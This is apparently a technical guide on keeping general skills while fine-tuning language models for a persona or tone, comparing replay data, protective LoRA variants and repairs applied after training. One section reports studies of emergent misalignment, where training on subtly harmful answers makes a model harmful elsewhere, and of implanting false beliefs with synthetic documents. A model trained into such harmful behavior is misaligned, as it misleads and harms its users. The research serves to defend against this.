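Replay also allows faster training. In other 6-million-parameter models, Marek and colleagues mixed replay text into every batch and trained at a high learning rate. The models reached the target loss much sooner than at a low rate and avoided most of the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes. A developer who has settled on a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ could therefore test 10⁻⁵ again after adding replay data.

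### Replay in behavioral training sets

Adding general data can affect the trained behavior as well as the model's other skills. The clearest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give harmful answers on one topic starts giving them on unrelated topics. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. One way they tried to stop the behavior from spreading was to add 5% general data, about 270 examples.

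Averaging their results over the four topics gives these percentages of answers:

| Training | Harmful, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Harmful, trained topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Harmful answers only | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| With 5% general instructions | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| With 5% own answers | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |

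Making general data five percent of the training set nearly stopped the behavior from spreading to other topics and left it at full strength on the trained topic. The model seems to learn from the mix where the behavior applies. Each result comes from a single run, with few test questions and another model judging the answers, but the pattern was similar in a 32-billion-parameter model.

If a company fine-tunes an assistant on friendly examples that are all about refunds, and the general data it adds contains only neutral answers, the assistant may learn to be friendly only about refunds. That is good when the behavior should stay narrow, but it could be a problem if the company wants its assistant to be friendly everywhere.

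The rate of incoherent answers is the closest measure of general capability in this study. Adding random general instructions didn't lower that rate, and adding more of them raised it. Using the starting model's own answers to the same prompts avoided the increase. This fits the Verilog result, where text from another source also did harm that the model's own text did not.

The KL penalty almost eliminated incoherent answers but halved the trained behavior. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the harmful answers, so it worked against what those examples taught. They found the same problem in a harmless task that gave arithmetic symbols new meanings. Models trained without the penalty solved 30% to 38% of the problems with changed symbols, while models trained with it solved at most 1%. A developer can avoid this conflict by computing the penalty only on general prompts where the behavior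 shouldn't appear, though Kaczér and colleagues didn't test that version.

A KL penalty may also keep a behavior narrow only while the penalty is in use. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which harmful behavior spread again after a little more training without the penalty.

### When replay weakens the behavior

Adding more general data can weaken what the model was meant to learn. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 synthetic documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes. The training shifted the models' activations toward the subject of the documents, even on unrelated text. In two of the models, removing this shift improved predictions of ordinary web text, so the shift had slightly reduced general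 capability.

Adding as few as 4,000 web texts to the same 40,000 documents reduced the shift considerably, and adding 80,000 brought it close to zero on one of the two measures. But the added text also weakened the 1-billion-parameter Llama's belief in the false facts. This tradeoff was much smaller in the other two models. Every model was still trained on all 40,000 documents, so the weaker belief can't be due to fewer examples.

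Replay examples can also differ from the behavioral examples in ways the developer didn't intend. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase harmful behavior almost at once, mostly because of the length of the responses. When the lengths were evened out, further training could again switch the models back and forth between harmful and normal behavior. Similarly, if all the persona examples are short and all the replay answers are long, a model might learn to use the persona only in short answers.

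To control where the behavior appears, a developer can choose the replay answers accordingly:

- If the persona should appear only in one product, the persona examples can include that product's system prompt, and the replay examples can leave it out or use other prompts.
- If it should appear everywhere, some ordinary questions need answers in the persona, with the facts unchanged. These count as behavioral examples, so they shouldn't have a KL penalty.
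- If it should disappear in certain outputs, such as code or JSON, the replay data should include those outputs in their normal form.

These suggestions follow from the experiments on harmful answers, and nobody seems to have tested them on a persona. A developer should measure the persona on both the trained topics and the topics in the replay data.

### Choosing the most useful examples

Some replay examples protect a model better than others. Kaczér and colleagues scored each general example by how much worse a misaligned model predicted its answer than the normal model did:

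score = (loss of misaligned model − loss of normal model) / loss of normal model

The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator. If the normal model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned model's is 1.5, the score is 0.5. If the misaligned model's loss is only 1.05, the score is 0.05, leaving little for the example to correct. The misaligned models were trained on other topics, so the method didn't require a model that had seen the new training data.

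Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and adding them made answers to general questions less coherent. With refusals removed, adding the selected 5% reduced harmful answers to general questions to 1.0% and incoherent ones to 13.4%, both lower than with the random 5%. The behavior on the trained topic did not weaken.

The same idea might work for protecting skills. The developer would train a trial version of the persona without replay, then find the general examples that this version predicts much worse than the starting model does. Those examples should show where forgetting is greatest. This method is untested. The persona's style could also distort the scores, so the developer should compare examples within one skill, such as math, as well as across the whole set.

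A developer can also train on only some of the target examples. In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models once on a full set of medical, legal or financial questions and recorded the size of the gradient for each example. They kept the half whose gradients were closest to the most common sizes, which left out examples that were unusually easy or hard for the model. Training on this half gave better answers than training on the full set, and they report much less forgetting. Some of the reduction in forgetting may be due to shorter training, since half the data takes half as many steps per pass.

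This method could work badly for training a persona. The examples with the most distinctive style may also produce unusually large gradients, and removing them would make the persona blander.

### A mixing budget for 2,000 persona examples

Suppose a company has 2,000 persona examples of 300 tokens each, or 600,000 tokens. If replay should make up a share s of all the training tokens, it needs

replay tokens = 600,000 × s / (1 − s)

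The number of training steps grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), as Kotha and Liang point out. These are the budgets for one pass at 5% and 25%, with 16 examples per batch and replay answers that also average 300 tokens:

| | 5% replay | 25% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Persona tokens | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Replay tokens | 31,600 | 200,000 |
| Replay examples | 105 | 667 |
| Replay examples per skill, for five skills | 21 | 133 |
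| Total tokens | 631,600 | 800,000 |
| Training steps | 132 | 167 |
| λ implied by the mixture | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The last row applies when persona and replay examples share a batch and the same next-token loss. With a replay share of s, the average loss is (1 − s) L_behavior + s L_replay, so λ is s / (1 − s). The λ of 10 in the math experiment therefore corresponds to a replay share of 91%. The strong protection in that experiment came from a much heavier weight on replay than either budget provides.

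Five percent is a reasonable first try. It matches the share that worked for harmful answers and provides 21 examples per skill, about the number that helped in the five-task experiment. A 1% share would provide only 20 examples, or four per skill. For a second pass, the developer should use new replay examples if possible, because they are easy to generate.

Answer length affects these numbers. If the replay answers are worked math solutions of 600 tokens each, about 53 of them make up 5% of the tokens. A developer who takes 5% of examples instead of tokens would include 105, and replay would then make up about 10% of the tokens.

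With a KL penalty, the developer can set the number of replay examples and their weight, λ, separately. By default, Marek and colleagues used one replay example for every four new ones. For this persona, each step would process 16 persona examples and 4 replay examples, or 500 replay examples over 125 steps. The developer could try λ at 0.1, 1 and 10 without changing the data.

To find out whether replay is worthwhile, the company should train one model without replay, one with 5% replay and one with 25%, using the same persona examples and number of passes for each. It can then compare checkpoints where the persona is equally strong. If 25% preserves no more skill than 5%, the smaller share is better, because training is faster and the persona is less likely to be confined to the trained topics. None of the replay prompts should come from the test questions, or the tests would overstate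 how much skill the model has kept.

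## Adapters built to protect existing knowledge

Replay data protects a skill by giving the model practice in it. Several modified versions of LoRA instead restrict where the update can go. For an input x, an adapter changes a matrix's output by BAx, so if BAx is zero for arithmetic prompts, the adapter can't disturb arithmetic in that matrix. The methods differ in what they protect:

- MiLoRA and OPLoRA protect the strongest directions of the original weights.
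- LoRA-Null, and CorDA in its knowledge-preserving mode, protect the outputs for a sample of general text.
- O-LoRA protects earlier adapters by keeping each new one perpendicular to them.
- LaLoRA penalizes movement in the adapter weights that affect old skills most.

Most of the evidence comes from training on math, code or common-sense questions, not on a behavior.

### Avoiding the strongest directions in the weights

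MiLoRA takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, as in the search for intruder dimensions. It is based on the assumption that the terms σuvᵀ with the largest σ hold most of the model's existing knowledge, so it initializes B and A from the r terms with the smallest σ and freezes the rest of the matrix. This restricts only the starting point, so training can still move the adapter into the directions with the largest σ.

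Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, keep the restriction in place throughout training:

1. Find the k strongest terms of W. Collect their output directions in a matrix U and their input directions in a matrix V.
2. Compute P = I − UUᵀ and Q = I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by Q removes the part of it that lies along the protected input directions. P does the same for outputs.
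3. Train A and B as usual, but use PBAQ as the update.

If v is a protected input direction, then Qv = 0, so the update adds nothing and the matrix still maps v to σu. Both projections are necessary. With P alone, the adapter could still map v to an unprotected output direction.

The guarantee is exact for the weights but much weaker for the model's answers, because an ordinary input mixes thousands of directions and the update can change the output for any part of the input outside the protected ones. With k = 128 protected directions and a matrix 4,096 wide, the update can still affect the other 3,968.

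Xiong and Xie trained Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three subjects, and after each run gave the model three tests from other subjects. Averaging those three tests gives these scores, in percent, with k = 128 for OPLoRA:

| Model | Trained on | Plain LoRA | MiLoRA | OPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Common sense | 30.8 | 29.4 | 31.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Math | 49.6 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Code | 56.1 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
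| Qwen2.5-7B | Common sense | 49.5 | 29.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 61.0 | 60.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

OPLoRA beats plain LoRA every time, but usually by less than a point. The 2-point gain comes almost entirely from one test of easy science questions, where the score rose from 62.2% to 67.3%. MiLoRA's large drop on Qwen also comes mostly from one test, a set of short programming problems. MiLoRA solved 2.6% of them, compared with 58.6% for plain LoRA. The drop is so steep that it looks more like a problem with the answer format than a loss of programming skill.

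The paper doesn't report the models' scores before fine-tuning, so they may have had little ability to lose under plain LoRA. Also, after Llama-2's common-sense training, a lighter version of OPLoRA (k = 16) has exactly the same three scores as plain LoRA, which is more likely a copying error than a coincidence.

OPLoRA's small benefit would make sense if plain LoRA already avoids the strong directions, as Mou and colleagues found for refusal training. A random update would place only about 3% of its squared size along 128 of 4,096 directions, so OPLoRA would have little to remove.

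### Avoiding directions that general text uses

A large σ means that the matrix amplifies a direction strongly, but ordinary text may rarely use that direction. *LoRA-Null* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks at the matrix's inputs instead of σ.

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the idea. Suppose that general text always enters as x = (1, 1), while a friendly reply enters as z = (2, 1). A rank-1 adapter has A = (1, −1) and B = (2, 1). Then

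Ax = 1 − 1 = 0, so BAx = (0, 0)

Az = 2 − 1 = 1, so BAz = (2, 1)

A reduces x to zero, so training B doesn't change the output for general text. The adapter can still change the friendly reply, even though z points in nearly the same direction as x.

LoRA-Null applies this to every matrix it adapts:

1. Run 256 samples from NQ Open, a set of factual questions, through the model, and record the inputs X that reach the matrix.
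2. Use the singular value decomposition of X to find the r directions that these inputs use least.
3. Take the part of W that reads those directions and split it into B and A. This makes AX close to zero.
4. Subtract BA from W and freeze the result. The frozen matrix and the adapter then add up to W, so the model starts out unchanged.
5. Train B and A together, or keep A frozen and train only B. Freezing A keeps AX close to zero until the end.

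CorDA uses the same kind of sample. It weights the decomposition of W by the covariance of the sampled inputs to rank the components by their importance for general text, then freezes the most important ones.

Tang and colleagues compared the methods by training Llama-2-7B on math problems, all at rank 128 and with the same settings. TriviaQA and NQ Open test factual recall, and GSM8K tests the new skill:

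| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5 | 18.8 | not reported |
| Plain LoRA | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| MiLoRA | 47.0 | 3.7 | 41.5 |
| CorDA | 49.0 | 7.2 | 41.5 |
| Random A, frozen | 45.0 | 3.1 | 35.6 |
| LoRA-Null, A and B trained | 50.0 | 8.0 | 44.4 |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen | 51.0 | 9.8 | 39.7 |

Plain LoRA lost 6.6 points on TriviaQA, while LoRA-Null with a frozen A lost 1.5. The control with a random A had the same number of trainable weights as the frozen LoRA-Null but forgot more and learned less, so the choice of directions clearly helped here. Raising the frozen LoRA-Null's rank to 235 gave it as many trainable weights as plain LoRA and increased its GSM8K score to 45.0% without lowering its TriviaQA score.

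LoRA-Null doesn't always preserve more knowledge than a random frozen A. After training on code, Llama-3-8B kept 62.8% on TriviaQA with the random frozen A, 61.8% with LoRA-Null and a frozen A, and 60.2% with plain LoRA. The random version also wrote worse code than LoRA-Null (40.4% on HumanEval, compared with 45.7%), so it may have preserved more knowledge because it learned less from the training.

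Instruction tuning is the closest of these experiments to behavioral training. Llama-2-7B scored 48.1% on TriviaQA after tuning with LoRA-Null (A and B trained), 47.1% with CorDA and 46.1% with plain LoRA. Llama-3-8B scored 64.3%, 62.2% and 60.3%, in the same order. In both models, LoRA-Null's chat quality on MT-Bench was about as good as plain LoRA's. Its gain of 2 to 4 points over plain LoRA on TriviaQA would be worth having if it also holds for a finished assistant.

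### What breaks the guarantee

Even in the most protective version, the NQ Open score fell by nearly half, from 18.8% to 9.8%, although NQ Open supplied the calibration text. Answer format may explain part of the drop. Plain LoRA scored almost nothing on NQ Open but 46% on TriviaQA, which suggests that many answers no longer matched the reference wording exactly. But there are also good reasons to expect that the adapter fails to protect some existing knowledge.

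The simplest failure occurs when the calibration data don't represent the skill. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the developer's sample omitted some general text whose input vector is (1, 0.8). Then A gives 0.2 instead of zero, and the output shifts by (0.4, 0.2). Similarly, a calibration set of a few hundred English trivia questions may not cover the directions the model uses for Thai, tool calls or long conversations.

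Even for the sample itself, AX is only close to zero. A few hundred passages can contain far more tokens than a matrix has input directions, so their activations may have some component in every direction. LoRA-Null therefore uses the directions in which those components are smallest.

The theorem in *LoRA-Null* covers one layer at a time and assumes that the layer's input hasn't changed. In a real model, the output of one adapted matrix passes through nonlinear functions and becomes the input of the next, so small unintended changes can grow from layer to layer.

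Suppose a function turns every negative number into zero, and general text always produces −0.05 at one position before this function. The next matrix then always receives zero at that position. Because the sample never uses that direction, LoRA-Null may well place the next adapter in it. If a leak of 0.1 then raises −0.05 to 0.05, the next matrix receives 0.05 in the direction its adapter reads, and B can multiply that value by any amount.

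### Keeping successive adapters apart

O-LoRA is designed for training a model on several tasks in a row. For example, a company might train its assistant to be friendly this year and add a refusal pattern next year. O-LoRA learns each task in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks.

One common way to protect existing knowledge is to freeze the old adapter and penalize overlap between it and the new one. If the old adapter uses the direction (1, 0) and the new one starts at (0.6, 0.8), their overlap is 0.6, and the penalty gradually pushes it toward zero. *DevFD* (2025), a study of detecting faked faces in images, argues that such a penalty isn't enough, because forgetting happens early in training, before the directions have become perpendicular.

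Even with better training, keeping the refusal adapter perpendicular to the friendliness adapter protects friendliness but not arithmetic, which depends on the original weights.

### Penalizing movement in important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, allows every weight to move but charges more for moving the important ones. It trains on

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

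where θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the new training and Fᵢ is its importance for the old skills. F is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability on old data. Suppose that one weight has F = 100 and another has F = 1. With λ = 1, moving the first by 0.1 costs 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 costs only 0.005.

The penalty is an approximation to the loss on the old data:

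1. Near θ*, we can write the old loss as a constant, plus a term for its slope, plus a term for its curvature.
2. The slope is about zero if the model has finished learning the old data, so drop it.
3. Keep the curvature of each weight separately and ignore interactions between weights. This leaves ½ Σ hᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where hᵢ is the curvature for weight i.
4. Use Fᵢ as an estimate of hᵢ, and add λ to control how much the old skills count.

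Steps 1 and 2 are the Laplace approximation, which uses a bell curve centered on θ* to describe the weight values compatible with the old data. In the simplified version from steps 3 and 4, each weight has variance 1/Fᵢ, so an important weight has a narrow curve and can move only a little.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) apply this to the adapter alone in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* and call the result LaLoRA. The weights θ are now the entries of A and B, and θ* holds their starting values. They estimate F from only twelve examples, one batch of four from each of three tests (WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag).

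B starts at zero, and the gradient for A contains B as a factor, so that gradient is also zero at the start and every entry of A gets an importance of zero. In Sliwa and colleagues' main run, 2,752,512 adapter weights had zero importance, exactly the number of entries in the A matrices. The penalty therefore holds back only B. It does this very effectively, since the most important tenth of the weights moved about 0.00013 on average, compared with 0.0145 in plain LoRA. But the importance of an entry in B depends on A, which is free to move, so the importance estimates become less accurate as training goes on.

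### How much LaLoRA preserved

Sliwa and colleagues trained the base model Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K for 15 passes, with rank-16 adapters on two attention matrices per layer. They measured old skills by the average of the same three tests that supplied the twelve examples. They also tried a plain L² penalty, which treats every adapter weight as equally important. These are averages over three seeds, in percent:

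| Method | λ | Old skills | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0 | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA | 1 | 62.7 | 26.2 |
| LaLoRA | 100 | 64.0 | 24.6 |
| LaLoRA | 10,000 | 65.2 | 25.8 |
| LaLoRA | 100,000 | 65.7 | 24.9 |
| LaLoRA | 1,000,000 | 65.9 | 22.3 |
| L² penalty | 0.0005 | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| L² penalty | 0.001 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| L² penalty | 0.1 | 65.7 | 18.4 |

With a penalty strength of λ = 100,000, LaLoRA scored 4.8 points higher than plain LoRA on the old skills and learned math equally well. Models trained with the strongest penalties all finished near 66% on the old skills, so the model probably started there, which would mean that LaLoRA prevented almost all the forgetting. In the same experiment, MiLoRA scored only 1.4 points higher than plain LoRA on the old skills.

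The L² penalty could match this retention only by giving up a quarter of the math score, so the importance estimates seem to matter here. They mattered less in the other experiments:

- When Llama-3.2-3B trained on MATH, a harder set of problems, an L² penalty kept 65.7% of old skills and reached 7.6% on the target. LaLoRA's strongest setting reached 65.9% and 6.6%, a difference within the noise.
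- When Llama-3.1-8B trained on math, LaLoRA raised old skills from 61.6% to 70.6% and the target score from 34.9% to 40.9%. An L² penalty reached 70.0% and 37.6%.

A penalty that improves the target score suggests that the plain run went on too long. In that run, the 8-billion-parameter model reached its best math score after 7 of the 15 passes, when it had lost about 5.4 points on its old skills. Stopping there would have given some of LaLoRA's benefit without the penalty.

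In the comparison of ranks from 1 to 64, forgetting grew with rank. LaLoRA improved the tradeoff across a wide range of ranks, so a developer can't get the same protection just by choosing a low rank.

Using the same three tests for the penalty and the evaluation favors LaLoRA. To check this, Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance from a single test, and either WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone reduced forgetting on all three. That is reassuring, but all three are multiple-choice tests of common sense or science, so it is unclear whether twelve such questions would protect a model's French or its ability to follow a word limit.

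### Whether plain LoRA had a fair chance

A new method can look better than plain LoRA only because the chosen learning rate suits it. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that fewer than 30% tuned the learning rate. They then searched for the best learning rate separately for plain LoRA and each of nine variants. Once tuned, all ten learned about equally well, typically scoring within 1 or 2 points of each other.

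Their results for MiLoRA show how a single rate can mislead. These are scores on math problems for Gemma-3-1B, at rank 128 and 64 examples per batch:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | 19.6 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8 | 17.9 |

MiLoRA scores 2 points higher than plain LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ but 2 points lower at 1.1 × 10⁻³, so a paper that tested only one rate could favor either method. When each method uses its best rate, plain LoRA is 0.5 points ahead. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly found that the advantage of variants designed to strengthen the gradients shrank as plain LoRA approached its best rate.

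Lee and colleagues measured only learning, and they note that some variants may still reduce forgetting. Their result therefore doesn't refute OPLoRA, LoRA-Null or LaLoRA, but it raises the question of how fairly these methods were compared with plain LoRA.

Xiong and Xie used one setting for every method, and two results suggest that it didn't suit all of them. PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the strongest directions, scored 28% on HellaSwag after Llama-2's common-sense training, where guessing would give 25%. OPLoRA also beat plain LoRA on the target task, by 49.4% to 44.9% on GSM8K for Llama-2. Plain LoRA can represent any update that OPLoRA can, so it should be able to learn at least as much with the right settings.

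Tang and colleagues likewise used the same training settings for all methods. Sliwa and colleagues tried three combinations of learning rate and batch size for plain LoRA, but chose the one with the best math score without considering forgetting. A lower learning rate might have learned nearly as much and forgotten less, as Lin and colleagues found for full fine-tuning.

The bias could also go the other way, because some of MiLoRA's poor retention in *OPLoRA* may come from an effectively higher learning rate. Lee and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss is about twice as high at MiLoRA's starting point as at plain LoRA's, so the same learning rate is effectively higher for MiLoRA.

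### When the extra work is justified

The OPLoRA, LoRA-Null and LaLoRA papers include no experiments on a tone, a persona or a refusal pattern. The closest evidence on refusals comes from the overlap penalty that Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried, and it isn't encouraging for methods that avoid strong directions in the weights.

Training a new tone also conflicts with LoRA-Null in a way that math training doesn't, because the method is designed to leave the model's outputs on its calibration text unchanged. If the company calibrates the adapter on ordinary customer questions, the replies may stay curt. It would be better to calibrate on text where the new tone shouldn't appear, such as code or JSON. Refusal patterns fit the method more naturally, because the model's behavior on ordinary requests should stay the same.

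Nor can any of these adapters be relied on to stop warm examples from teaching a model to agree with false beliefs.

For most behavioral training, a lower learning rate, an earlier checkpoint and a little replay data are better first steps than a protective adapter. They work with any standard training software, and the evidence for them is stronger. A protective adapter is worth testing when one important skill still declines after these steps and the developer has prompts that represent that skill well.

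In that case, an L² penalty is the easiest to try, since it needs no data. LaLoRA is the natural one to try next. Estimating the importance took less than a second per data set for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the penalty added under 1% to the time per training step. A KL penalty on the same prompts acts directly on the outputs, but it requires running the model on them throughout training.

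OPLoRA is slower than plain LoRA, taking 6 hours 12 minutes in one run compared with 5 hours 13 minutes. MiLoRA, CorDA and LoRA-Null alter the frozen matrix as well as adding an adapter, so removing the adapter no longer restores the starting model. The developer has to keep the original weights too.

To compare any of these methods fairly with plain LoRA, the developer needs to tune plain LoRA's learning rate separately and compare models that show the trained behavior equally strongly. With three seeds per method, random variation would probably hide a half-point gain like OPLoRA's, but a gain of 4 or 5 points like LaLoRA's should be easy to see.

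## Recovering lost skills after training

A fine-tuned model may have the right tone but damaged arithmetic. The developer can retrain with gentler settings or replay data, or repair the existing model. The right repair depends on whether training erased the skill or the model merely stopped using it.

### Erased skills and hidden skills

A fine-tuned model can score very low on a benchmark and still have the skill being tested. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on the multiple-choice medical questions of MedQA, and its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The same model still solved 26.4% of the problems in MATH-500, down from 53.2%. Those problems are much harder, so the model can't have forgotten grade-school arithmetic. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples and the MATH-500 prompts had none, so the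 model may have responded badly to the prompts with examples. Or it may have answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

One explanation for hidden skills is that a model has to infer its task from the prompt, and training on one task makes it infer that task too often. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) studies this explanation. Zheng and colleagues (2025) call it "spurious forgetting" when a score falls because the model no longer applies its knowledge to the task. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers as evidence that some losses are changes in how a model uses knowledge it has kept.

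The easiest way to test whether a model still has a skill it seems to have lost is to change the prompt. A developer can ask the model to show its working, add or remove examples, or put the question in another language, so that the prompt looks less like the training data. If the skill comes back, training didn't erase it, but a skill that doesn't come back may still be there, because a trained habit can override an instruction. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, three models trained to estimate nutrition from English meal descriptions were given descriptions in other languages and explicitly told to answer in the same language. They did so 1.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% before training. It seems unlikely that they had lost the ability to use every language except English.

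Brief retraining can also test whether a skill that seems lost is still in the model. A model can't learn arithmetic from twenty examples, so if twenty examples restore it, most of the skill was still there. Recovery after thousands of examples is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the skill again. Testing parts of the skill that the examples left out, such as percentages after retraining on addition, helps show whether the model relearned the skill.

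The best evidence that a fine-tuned model can keep a skill it appears to have lost comes from HyperRepair. After Qwen2.5-7B had learned to classify requests to a voice assistant, its score on the MATH benchmark fell from 39.3% to 0%. Adding a network with 9.6 million parameters, while keeping the fine-tuned weights frozen, raised the score to 35.8%. A network that small could hardly solve competition problems by itself, so the frozen model must have kept much of the skill.

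When fine-tuning hides a skill, users still lose it, because they won't know the prompt that reveals it. But if the developer finds that the skill is only hidden, a small repair may be enough to restore it.

### Scaling the update

The simplest repair keeps only part of the weight change. If W₀ is a matrix before training and W₁ the same matrix afterwards, the developer uses

W(t) = W₀ + t(W₁ − W₀)

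Mixing the starting model's weights with the fine-tuned model's weights can recover some lost skills. Each mixed weight is (1 − t) × the starting weight + t × the fine-tuned weight, so t = 0 gives the starting model, t = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and t = 0.5 gives the average of their weights. This method requires no training data, only both sets of weights and tests to choose t.

For a LoRA adapter, W₁ − W₀ is (α/r)BA, so

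W(t) = W₀ + t(α/r)BA

The developer multiplies the adapter's scaling factor by t. For a rank-16 adapter trained with α = 32, lowering α to 16 gives t = 0.5. Multiplying both A and B by 0.5 would be a mistake because it would reduce their product to a quarter of its original value.

The behavior and the other skills need not change at the same rate as t falls. Suppose the model's internal score for a friendly opening, minus its score for a curt one, rises in a straight line from −2 at t = 0 to 6 at t = 1. The probability of the friendly opening is then

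p = 1 / (1 + e^−(8t − 2))

This is 12% at t = 0, 88% at t = 0.5 and almost 100% at t = 1. The second half of the update adds only 12 points of friendliness, but it may still do a lot of damage to math. These invented scores illustrate how a developer could choose t:

| t | Friendly replies | Math | Questions with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 80% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 80% | 69% |
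| 0.5 | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 76% | 62% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 61% |

If the company needs 85% friendly replies, t = 0.5 is the best choice here, since the formula gives only 83% at t = 0.45. Scaling to 0.5 recovers 9 of the 10 points lost in math but only 3 of the 11 lost on false beliefs. I've made the loss on false beliefs rise and fall with friendliness, as it would if friendliness itself led the model to agree with users.

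Abro and Tahir's results for Qwen3.5-4B show the same unevenness in a real model, in percent:

| Trained on | Test | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | MedQA | 63.1 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
| MedQA | GSM8K | 93.0 | 85.9 | 1.1 |
| WinoGrande | WinoGrande | 63.9 | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| WinoGrande | GSM8K | 93.0 | 91.7 | 57.1 |

After MedQA training, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones restored nearly all of the model's arithmetic skill without lowering its medical score. After WinoGrande training, averaging removed about 15% of what the model had learned from that training. Neither recovery proves that the skill was hidden, because averaging moves the weights halfway back to their original values.

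These models were fully fine-tuned on question-answering tasks, and Abro and Tahir tried only t = 0.5. A developer scaling a LoRA adapter for tone should try several values.

### Filtering the update

Scaling shrinks the useful and harmful parts of an update equally. Abro and Tahir try to separate them with a method called DG-Hard. They assume that full fine-tuning produces a few strong directions, which carry the new task, plus weak changes in all other directions, which resemble random noise. For each weight matrix, the method works as follows:

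1. Subtract the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights, and take the singular value decomposition of the difference.
2. Find the median singular value. Most directions are supposedly noise, so the median indicates how strong the noise is.
3. Set a threshold from the median and the shape of the matrix. For a square matrix, it is 2.858 times the median.
4. Keep the directions above the threshold, remove the rest, and add the result to the starting weights.

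If the median is 0.01, for instance, the method keeps a direction with strength 0.05 and removes one with strength 0.02. It kept only 30 of 3,072 directions in one Llama matrix. The method needs both checkpoints but no data, and takes at most three minutes on one GPU for models of this size.

Abro and Tahir trained Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. They measured recovery as

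recovered = (repaired score − fine-tuned score) / (starting score − fine-tuned score)

DG-Hard raised the collapsed GSM8K score from 1.1% to 81.6%, recovering 88% of the loss from the original 93.0%. Across all 30 losses, it recovered 81% on average, compared with 76% for plain averaging. It had a larger advantage in keeping the accidental gains on other benchmarks, preserving 73% of them compared with 56% for plain averaging.

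Abro and Tahir report that DG-Hard kept 97.3% of the fine-tuned models' target scores, but this overstates how much of the trained skill survived, because the scores include what the models could do before training. On ReClor, a logical reasoning test, Llama scored 48.6% before training, 68.0% after it and 60.4% after the repair, so it kept 89% of its score but only 61% of its gain. Over the six Llama runs with substantial gains, DG-Hard kept about 79% of the total gain, and averaging kept about 83%. For Qwen, DG-Hard kept about 95% and averaging about 93%.

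Nobody has tested DG-Hard on a tone or persona, and its effect on refusals gives some reason for caution. Training on WikiQA accidentally raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%, and DG-Hard brought it down to 4.0%. A developer who had deliberately trained the model to refuse more would need to check that the filter kept the new refusals.

DG-Hard is also of little use for a LoRA adapter. A rank-16 update to a 4096-by-4096 matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the median is zero, the threshold is zero and the filter removes nothing. In LoRA models, the harm may even lie in the strongest directions, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found when they shrank intruder dimensions.

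Training with LoRA from the start might have made this repair unnecessary. A rank-16 LoRA model trained on the same medical questions scored 73.2% on MedQA and 90.2% on GSM8K. Removing its adapter would restore the starting model exactly, but the medical gain would be lost.

### Adding a gated correction

HyperRepair leaves the fine-tuned model alone and adds a small network beside it. This network reads the model's internal activations and computes a correction to the final ones, just before the model chooses a token:

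h_repaired = h + λ(x) × h_correction

The gate λ(x) should be near 1 when the prompt x is a general one, which needs the repair, and near 0 when x comes from the trained domain, where the repair should leave the model's behavior unchanged.

A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the weights of the correction network. The hypernetwork takes as input a "fingerprint" of the damaged model, which is the difference between its average activations and the starting model's on 150 general prompts. Repairing a new model therefore requires no labeled examples or further training, and generating the repair takes less than a minute.

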